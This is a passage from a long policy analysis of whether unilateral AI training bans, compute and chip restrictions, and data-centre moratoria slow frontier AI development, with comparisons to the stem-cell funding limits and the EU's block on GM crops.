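If the ban ends after 12 months and the leader resumes at 1.2 times its old pace, it needs 10 more months to make 12 months of its old progress. It reaches that level at month 22, 10 months late. The world's delay depends on who gets there first. A follower with r = 1 arrives at month 18, so the delay is 6 months, the same as after a permanent stop. A follower with r = 0.7 would arrive at month 23, after the leader, so the delay is 10 months.

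In both cases, the follower catches up with the paused leader at month 6. By month 12, the follower is ahead by 6 months of progress at full pace, or by about 4 months at r = 0.7. The former leader regains first place around month 20 if the follower moves at r = 0.7, but not until month 42 if it moves at full pace. A government that pauses can therefore gain time for the world and still dislike the result, because its rival leads for part of that time.

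These calculations assume that each country's pace is independent of the other's, except for the factor r. But a leader that resumed development could learn from the follower that had passed it, as the follower once learned from the leader, and would then catch up sooner.

### Would followers slow down with nobody to follow?

Followers get part of their speed from the leader. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, because distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit. They can also copy proven techniques, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, and sometimes steal secrets.

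It is uncertain how much distillation helps Chinese developers, but ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing capacity as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past growth in capability with compute, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation cuts this lead by about half, or 6.5 months, which would explain why the measured lag is closer to seven months. The estimate rests partly on experiments DeepSeek published about distilling its R1 model, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce.

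IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of r. If Chinese developers had nobody to learn from, they would reach each level 13 or 14 months after the Americans would have. After an American stop, the delay would start at about 7 months, because they could still learn from the last American models, and climb towards 13 or 14. For a level one year ahead, a delay of 13.5 months corresponds to r of about 0.65. For more distant levels, r would rise towards 1, because in this calculation losing the leader adds a fixed number of months. r would stay lower if a developer at the front always progresses more slowly, for example because it has to try ideas that fail.

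Chinese developers appear to make heavy use of American models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had used about 16 million requests to distill its models, roughly 13 million of them from MiniMax. In September it attributed 151 million such requests to Alibaba. But the number of requests is a poor measure of how much a model improved, and the figures come from a company that wants stricter rules on distillation.

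American developers now try to prevent distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough, because resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and a model that writes software has to show the customer its code and actions even if its reasoning is hidden. If the measures work, Chinese developers will fall further behind now, but a later American stop will slow them less because they will already be getting less help from American models. In IFP's terms, the two effects offset each other, and the eventual delay remains 13 or 14 months.

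Suppose the United States made its developers wait an extra six months before releasing each new model but let them keep training. American development would continue, while Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from each new American model. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real American lead and perhaps widen it. A ban that delays only deployment at home can therefore slow development abroad, a possibility the common argument leaves out. It would not slow the frontier, because American companies would still be training the most advanced models.

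Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better algorithms faster, since those with more can run more experiments. This weakens the objection that Chinese companies would slow down little if American ones stopped, because having fewer chips has taught them to use chips better. Chinese developers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but their American rivals can use those too.

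### How much ground a compute restriction gives away

Estimates of the American advantage in computing capacity vary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from ten to one. Because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, the advantage in months varies proportionally less than the compute ratio. If 16 times the compute corresponds to 13 months, each doubling adds about 3.25 months, and an advantage of nine to one corresponds to about 10 months.

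The same calculation applies to a partial ban. If American developers gave up half of their training compute, they would lose about 3.25 months of their lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is about the whole lead that Epoch measures. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing development through such limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is compute rather than a few months of research, because more capable AI lets a country with more chips run more AI researchers. On that view, each doubling of compute will soon be worth more than 3.25 months.

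### Compute keeps growing during a slowdown

Gan, whose model of three racing developers appeared in the previous section, also derives how much an individual developer's arrival changes when it cuts its research. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of the compute a developer uses, so research capacity doubles only once a year while compute doubles every six months. A developer that spends a share q of its compute on research, instead of the full-speed share of one half, still has to complete the same total amount of research. This gives an arrival date, in months, of

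T(q) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/q)).

The number 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, the amount of research completed in 18 months at full speed. When the share q is 0.5, arrival is at 18 months. Halving q to 0.25 delays arrival by only 4.1 months, to 22.1 months. If compute did not grow, and full speed still took 18 months, the same cut would delay arrival by about 7.5 months, to 25.5 months. Compute growth removes almost half of the delay because the slower developer does more of its work later, with more chips.

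A complete pause loses even more of its effect. If a developer in Gan's model did no research for the first 12 months and then worked at full speed, it would finish after about 23 months, only 5 months late. This rebound is much weaker if the pause comes late. A 12-month pause that begins in month 15, when the developer is about halfway up the model's capability scale, delays the finish by 10 to 11 months, because little research remains for the extra chips to speed up.

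Gan assumed both the growth of compute and the square root. If compute grew more slowly, a pause would lose less of its effect. Gan also assumed that the developer loses no staff or skill during the pause, which may be unrealistic if the pause is long.

### The overhang objection

The critics of a pause in 2023 who expected rebound also feared a "compute overhang", a stock of chips capable of training far stronger models than any that existed. They worried that capabilities would jump when the pause ended, leaving society less time to adapt than a gradual rise would. The strong form of the objection is that a pause would slow AI only briefly and make the later stages more dangerous.

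Gan's model cannot be used to determine whether a jump is more dangerous. In the model, the danger of advancing from one capability level to the next depends on how much safety researchers have learned, but not on how fast the developer makes that step, which is the critics' concern.

A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it well, even if developers later make up the lost time. In Gan's main case, one year of safety research at the usual effort cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan chose that rate of learning to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Amodei makes a similar argument without numbers. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones, but that researchers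 can learn much from current models.

Bans can also reduce the overhang by discouraging investment. Gan's rebound requires developers to keep adding chips at the normal rate while they are banned from training with them. If their computing capacity stopped growing for the 12 months of the pause and then resumed its old growth, arrival would come 12 months late instead of 5. Developers would keep receiving chips under existing contracts during a short ban, but investors would have little reason to finance new data centres during a long one, unless developers could earn enough by serving customers with existing models. The expected length of a ban therefore matters as well as its actual length, since developers who know that a ban will end in a year will prepare for that date.

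A leader that resumed at 1.2 times its old pace after a 12-month pause would need six years from the start of the pause to get back to its old schedule, and longer if the extra speed faded. It would still be several months behind during the years that matter most to people who expect critical capabilities soon.

### Would China race on?

The fourth premise is usually about China, and many who use it assume the Chinese government would keep racing without restraint. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's view that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this zero-sum view as common among American policymakers and think tanks. China's AI rules offer some evidence on whether its government puts speed above everything else.

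Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register the service with the government and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval. The government held back one of its leading companies for months, which suggests that speed is not its only concern.

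However, China's filing rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, and Baidu announced its next major version, Ernie 4.0, in October. Like Italy's block of ChatGPT, the rules restrict deployment but not training. They show that Beijing will accept commercial costs to control what its citizens read, but they are weak evidence of whether it would restrain research.

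China's treatment of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI, is better evidence because chips are an input to development. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese officials then reportedly told companies to buy it only when necessary, although they later approved some purchases. Chinese developers were short of computing capacity, so the restrictions probably slowed them. The government seems to have accepted slower progress for a time to protect demand for Chinese chips and reduce its dependence on an American supplier. So Beijing does not always choose the fastest path. But a country that expected to compete for decades might do the same, so this choice does not suggest that China would stop if the United States did.

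Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries should not give up AI regulation to stay ahead. He argues that leads do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A country that gives up safety rules for speed would then bear permanent risks for an advantage that disappears within months. He adds that well-designed rules often don't slow companies down, and that without them each country's rush to get ahead makes all countries less safe.

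This is a strong argument against abandoning regulation but a weak one for a ban by a single country. If advantages disappear so quickly, L is small, and the country that stops gains little time. Abiri's point about rules that do not slow companies does not apply to a training ban, which is meant to slow them. His figures also end before the estimates in the table above, most of which put the followers six months or more behind. If the gap closed because Chinese developers learned from American ones, that would not show that they could advance as fast alone.

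The best argument that China would race on is that an American stop would give Chinese developers their first chance to lead, so they could gain more than they could by catching up. The Chinese government would also have reason to suspect that the stop was a trick or wouldn't last. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's slowdown proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". That reaction is easy to understand, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

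American companies benefit from this argument, so their version of it calls for careful reading. Anthropic argues that the United States mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage by making it easier for China to catch up, and the policies it favours would also protect it from Chinese competitors. Qian thinks American fear of losing to China comes more from anxiety than from evidence. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian they would be comfortable slowing down if the American lead were larger, but none could clearly say how large. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under serious discussion would set the United States back only 1 or 2 percent in the race, and notes that Pause AI, a group that does want to halt development, mainly asks for an international treaty.

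Beijing's intentions affect the delay less than its resources do. A government that wants to race still needs chips and researchers, and it already has reason to use most of what it has. It could use them differently, though, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing capacity while American companies cannot. If four Chinese developers of equal size merged their chips into one project, it would have four times the compute of each, or two doublings. At 3.25 months per doubling, pooling would save 6.5 months, which is as much as IFP thinks Chinese developers would lose if they could no longer distil American models.

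## Can limits on chips, electricity and data centres slow training?

Limits on chips, electricity or data centres take away what a training run needs, so the common argument's first premise, that a national block doesn't stop training, doesn't apply to them. These limits can still fail if developers get the inputs elsewhere or learn to do more with what they have.

### Few suppliers and very large sites

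Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A government with authority over any of these three companies can cut off many developers at once. Algorithms have no such bottleneck, since researchers can remember them and take them to a new employer.

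Large data centres are also hard to hide. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use, and the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year.

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares cover all AI chips, not only those that frontier developers use. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an American rule that bound these five companies would reach most of it. China has some leverage too, because it refines roughly 90 percent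 of the world's rare earths, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

### How much progress comes from compute?

Developers improve their models partly by training them with more compute and partly by finding better algorithms, which achieve the same ability with less compute. Researchers multiply the two to get *effective compute*. If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by a factor c × a. Suppose that capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. A freeze on compute then leaves this fraction of the former pace:

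pace left = ln a / ln(c × a).

If compute grows fivefold a year (c = 5) and efficiency grows threefold (a = 3), freezing compute leaves ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41 percent, of the previous rate of progress. A capability level that was 12 months away would then take almost 30 months to reach. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the freeze leaves ln 6 / ln 30, or about 53 percent, and the same level takes about 23 months.

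Growth in efficiency is less certain than growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, freezing it could leave progress at anywhere from 29 to 69 percent of its former pace.

Slower growth in compute slows frontier AI development less than a freeze does. If compute grew by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of five, which is half the former rate on a logarithmic scale, development would continue at about 70 percent of its former pace.

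### Finding algorithms takes compute too

The 41 percent figure assumes that researchers would go on finding better algorithms at the old rate. They test most of their ideas by training models, however, so a freeze would also limit their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research, which can be written as

growth rate of efficiency ∝ E^λ / A^β.

E is the compute available for experiments, and A is the efficiency researchers have reached. λ measures how much researchers benefit from extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While E keeps growing, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. When E stops growing, A continues to rise for a time, but each further improvement takes longer and its growth fades towards zero.

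The true figure could also be higher, because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of the equation that includes researchers' labour as well as compute. They cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α, the weight on labour, and about 0.95 for λ/β.

If AI systems did all of this labour on a fixed stock of chips, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find the next gain sooner. Progress would speed up without new chips if α × λ/β were greater than 1. With the OpenAI estimates it is 0.64, so progress would still fade, but more slowly.

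| What drives the search for algorithms | Pace in year 1 of a freeze | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the freeze doesn't touch | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Compute alone | 27% | 16% | 11% |
| Compute and AI researchers running on the frozen chips | 34% | 26% | 20% |

(Percentages of the pace before the freeze, calculated with c = 5, a = 3 at the start, and β = 1, which means that when efficiency has doubled, the same compute improves it half as fast.)

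These figures are illustrations, and the last row depends on estimates from a period when people did nearly all the research. If λ/β were above 1.5, progress would speed up even with compute frozen, which researchers call a *software-only singularity*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once models could complete tasks that take people tens of hours, a level that the best models of 2026 have approached.

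### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. If compute is the only limit on research, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When they let the number of researchers keep growing as before, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

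OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute up to 2030 implies that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In a projection based on that forecast, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. For 80 percent reliability on those tasks, the delay would be seven years.

The delays are longer for harder tasks because models reach easier levels before the slowdown begins. A week-long horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by only two years. A restriction that permanently slowed compute growth would have the same effect.

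To test one part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Horizons were nearly three times as long with ten times the training compute, and the pattern was fairly regular, though the gains levelled off a little for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown would delay the week-long horizon by seven years instead of two.

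The forecast is based on only two families of open-weight models, which the researchers acknowledge is thin evidence, and they assume there will be no software-only singularity. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month trend, so the forecast dates are probably too late. The proportional link between compute and progress is the more useful result, but only while chips, rather than researchers' labour, are the main limit on research.

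### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

Export controls are the longest-running restriction on compute. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the US government restricted those a year later. The United States and its allies also limited sales of chip-making machines to China.

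Chinese developers had far fewer chips than American ones. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had fallen.

The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence is reporting from Chinese chip markets, including interviews, sale contracts and photographs of the chips. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion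 of exports to China.

Chinese factories have not made up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The think tank IFP says Huawei cannot produce at scale because of the controls on chip-making equipment.

A lack of money could also explain why Chinese developers have fewer chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The smuggling supports his claim, because buyers wouldn't need smugglers if they could easily buy the chips legally.

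Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed anyway. They write that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tighter restrictions, and that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient industry. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

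The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, says that American models led Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. It also reports that by March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the American model would win about 56 percent of votes between the two.

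The gap narrowed, but by less than it appears from these numbers. OpenRouter's traffic partly reflects price, and people voting on answers to ordinary questions may not notice that the better model is stronger on difficult ones. Measured in months, as in the previous section, Chinese models were still well behind. Smuggled chips also supply a third of China's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of self-sufficiency.

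The controls should be judged against how China would have done if it could have bought chips freely, so a narrower gap doesn't show that they had no effect. At the rate used earlier, 3.25 months of progress for each doubling of compute, the controls set Chinese developers back about three months if they would otherwise have had twice as many chips, and 6.5 months if they would have had four times as many. Nobody knows how many more chips they would have had. Chinese developers could have hidden a delay of that size by learning from American models.

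In January 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened the controls and began considering licences case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so a million would increase China's stock at the end of 2025 by roughly half, worth about two months at the same rate. Actual sales may be far lower because Beijing is reluctant to let Chinese developers buy the H200.

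Chip controls don't delay the frontier while the country they restrict is behind it, even if they work perfectly. They could slightly speed it up if chips that would have gone to China go to American developers instead. This was plausible in 2026 because chip production had begun to limit how fast companies could add AI compute, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Chip controls would matter more to the frontier if American developers stopped, because the controls would then make Chinese developers take longer to catch up and pass them.

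### New York's moratorium

Restrictions on data centres in the United States apply where most frontier developers work. Supporters of these restrictions mainly worry about electricity bills, water and noise.

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres in June 2026, but it had not become law by late November. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A moratorium is now in force under an executive order that Hochul signed in July, two months after she ruled out a pause.

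The order lasts up to a year and covers data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. The bill would cover data centres from 20 megawatts and make them produce their own energy, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Some of the bill's rules would be permanent, including a requirement for 90 percent renewable energy by 2040. The bill would exempt only data centres for public research, while the order has wider exemptions, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026).

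New York's statewide data centre moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Governor Hochul said the state had 30 applications pending. The town of East Fishkill had already adopted its own three-year moratorium in June, heading off a proposal for a one-gigawatt site that was potentially the largest in the state, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026).

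Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's order over the bill. The industry evidently expects the order to harm it less.

### The pauses in Texas

Texas matters more because companies want to build so much there. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of their applications (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT also stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

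The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre.

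The restrictions could soon tighten again. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. She takes office in January.

The queue that Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit contained more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centres, with a total demand of 474 gigawatts. Companies were never going to build most of these projects. The record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts, and according to S&P Global, all American data centres will draw 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026. In September, ERCOT put only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others from its first group study.

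### Local refusals

Outside New York and Texas, the resistance is mostly local. Companies cancelled at least $260 billion of data-centre investment in 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to a count by Heatmap, a news and data company, reported in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). They cancelled about half of that investment between July and September. Around half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled.

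The research group Data Center Watch counts data centre projects that were delayed or blocked. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The group found another 45, worth $68 billion, from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

Opponents don't always manage to block data centres. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and builders started work on it weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). In Maine, the legislature passed a statewide moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

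Dollar totals are a poor measure of computing capacity. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that companies cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025, which would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. S&P Global's numbers imply that American data centres' demand will grow by about 18 gigawatts in 2026. The cancellations therefore removed about a quarter of a year's growth, if the developers built nothing in their place.

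### Were projects stopped or moved?

Many developers probably did build, or will build, somewhere else. Cancellations typically come during land acquisition, zoning and planning, before developers have invested in physical infrastructure, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). A company that gives up at that stage loses some time and fees but can still spend its construction money on another site. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, expects data centres to move to states with more favourable rules (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that they could go abroad. Both are predictions, and the counts of cancelled projects don't show where the developers went next.

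The effect on training also depends on whether chips or buildings are scarcer. If chip production is the limit, as CNAS found in May, refusing a data centre in New York doesn't reduce the number of chips, because they go to a building in another state. If there are too few buildings with power, each refusal leaves some chips idle. That may already be happening in places. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could face delays, partly for lack of power and grid equipment.

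If refusals do reduce the compute available to a frontier developer, then at 3.25 months per doubling, a 5 percent loss would delay progress by about a week and a 25 percent loss by about six weeks. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so any delay from a project that New York blocked in July 2026 would probably not begin before the second half of 2027.

Frontier developers would be among the last to run short of compute. Epoch AI reports that most AI compute probably goes to other users, so the leading developers can grow by taking a larger share of the existing supply. A developer with a tenth of all compute could expand fivefold, which is a year's growth at recent rates, if it could outbid other customers to raise its share to half.

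A nationwide ban on new power for data centres would be much stronger than today's scattered refusals, but it would not freeze compute, because companies could put newer chips in old buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance doubled every nine months while power needs doubled every year, which means performance per watt rose by about 26 percent a year. If compute grew only at that rate and algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, progress would continue at about 49 percent of its former pace, compared with 41 percent under a full freeze.

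### Do data-centre bans miss the dangerous work?

Leahy and Alfour object to data-centre bans partly because algorithms improve quickly. They write that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may originally have cost about $43,000, and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

That is nearly a 600-fold fall over about seven years, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. Part of the fall came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms. The example therefore suggests that efficiency grows more slowly than the factor of three used above. It also concerns the cost of repeating an old result. Developers have so far advanced the frontier by combining better algorithms with far more compute, and with compute frozen they would probably progress at less than half their former pace.

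The objection is stronger against the moratoria that American states have adopted or proposed. New York's order restricts data centres by size, so it can block one meant for video streaming or office software while a developer trains its next model in an existing one. It could also miss a training cluster spread over several smaller sites. Six 49-megawatt sites would together draw almost as much power as Colossus did in March 2025, and none would reach the order's threshold, although training across separate sites is harder.

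Leahy and Alfour also call a ban by the United States alone "unilateral disarmament", because the same chips serve science, business and the armed forces. A limit on compute does harm these other users, starting with those who cannot outbid a frontier developer. A government that wants only to slow the frontier would do them less harm by capping the compute that any one developer may use for research and training. However, the government would then have to know what each developer's chips are used for, which is much harder to check than whether a data centre exists.

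## Have bans slowed other technologies?

Italy's block of ChatGPT lasted four weeks and the American order on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, both too short to show much about how bans affect development. Governments have restricted some older technologies for years, and researchers have counted the papers, field trials and investments that followed. Most of these studies compare one place with another, so they show where work on a technology stopped more clearly than how long the restrictions delayed the world's best version of it.

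### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists destroyed embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that laboratories keep growing), but not for creating or studying new ones. Private, state and local funders could still pay for both. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them of little use for treating patients.

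Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting citations. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, as a sign of research that built on them. For comparison they used papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes that American scientists also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy didn't touch. Their estimate amounts to

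effect = (US growth ÷ foreign growth, stem cells) / (US growth ÷ foreign growth, RNAi).

A result of 1 means no effect. Dividing by the RNAi figure removes trends that affected all American biology, such as growing competition from Asia.

American stem-cell research was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall was 29 percent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Research at the 25 top-ranked American universities recovered almost completely, while research at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work in laboratories separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001. Several states also promised money, but little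 of it had arrived when the recovery began.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Furman and colleagues estimate that projects take six months to a year from start to publication, so many of the papers missing in 2001 would have come from work begun in 2000, before Bush took office. They suggest that uncertainty around the election discouraged researchers. When they used other kinds of stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNAi, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists could switch between the two fields. But switching would have raised American output in the other field and made the shortfall look larger. The RNAi figures may therefore overstate the policy's effect, unless laboratories that used both kinds of cells cut back on both.

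Foreign laboratories apparently did not speed up to make up for the American shortfall. Stem-cell research outside the United States grew about as fast as expected from the growth of RNAi research. American and foreign scientists had published similar numbers of stem-cell papers before 2001, so an average American shortfall of 41 percent from 2002 to 2007 would mean roughly a fifth fewer papers worldwide. A restriction in one country may therefore have slowed the whole field for several years, even though other countries were free to continue.

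However, the policy withheld federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research but did not forbid the work. The federal government spent only about $24 million on this research in 2005, an amount private donors could roughly match. Frontier AI developers do not depend on federal grants, so withholding them would have little effect. A training ban would also forbid privately funded work, so donations could not offset it.

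### Europe's block on genetically modified crops

The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for sale from October 1998 until 2004. In June 1999, several governments agreed to block approvals until the law became stricter. This moratorium resembled a release ban, since companies could still do research and plant experimental fields. If release bans don't stop development, as is commonly argued, companies should have kept developing GM crops.

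Field trials of genetically modified plants fell sharply in Europe in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found that the number of trials notified to EU governments fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) reports that notifications peaked at 264 in 1997, fell to a low of 56 in 2002 and partly recovered to 111 in 2007. In the United States, the number peaked at 1,141 in 2002, the year of Europe's low. Only the trends are comparable, because American developers had to file every year and most European ones did not.

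A ban on sales could have this effect because a GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and companies must complete long, expensive field trials before they can apply for approval. A company that expects no approval has little reason to pay for these trials. This is an unusually strong form of the market-size effect, because the block closed the whole European market to new GM crops with no reopening date.

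An EU survey suggests that companies cut earlier stages of research as well. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reports that 39 percent of respondents, and 61 percent of those in the private sector, had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22 percent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling. That would be more than half of those who cancelled if the 22 percent is a share of everyone surveyed, but a minority if it is a share of only those who cancelled.

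Many Europeans also rejected GM food, and vandals destroyed some of the trials. These pressures outlasted the moratorium, which may be why trials never returned to their old level. Of the 111 notifications in 2007, 31 went to countries that had joined the EU since 2004, leaving about 80 in the older member states. WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012) reported 41 applications in the first five months of 2012, 10 of them for developing plants with new or improved traits. The moratorium itself may also have done lasting damage if companies moved their research elsewhere and saw no reason to bring it back.

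In January 2012 the German chemical group BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science division to North Carolina, with the loss of 140 jobs in Europe (Chemistry World, *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations*). The division's president blamed Europe's "socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions" (ISAAA, *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S*, 2012). The division had used a site in North Carolina since 1998 (BASF, 2012). A year after the announcement, BASF stopped seeking European approval for its GM potatoes but expanded its research on resistance to fungal disease to include maize (BASF, 2013).

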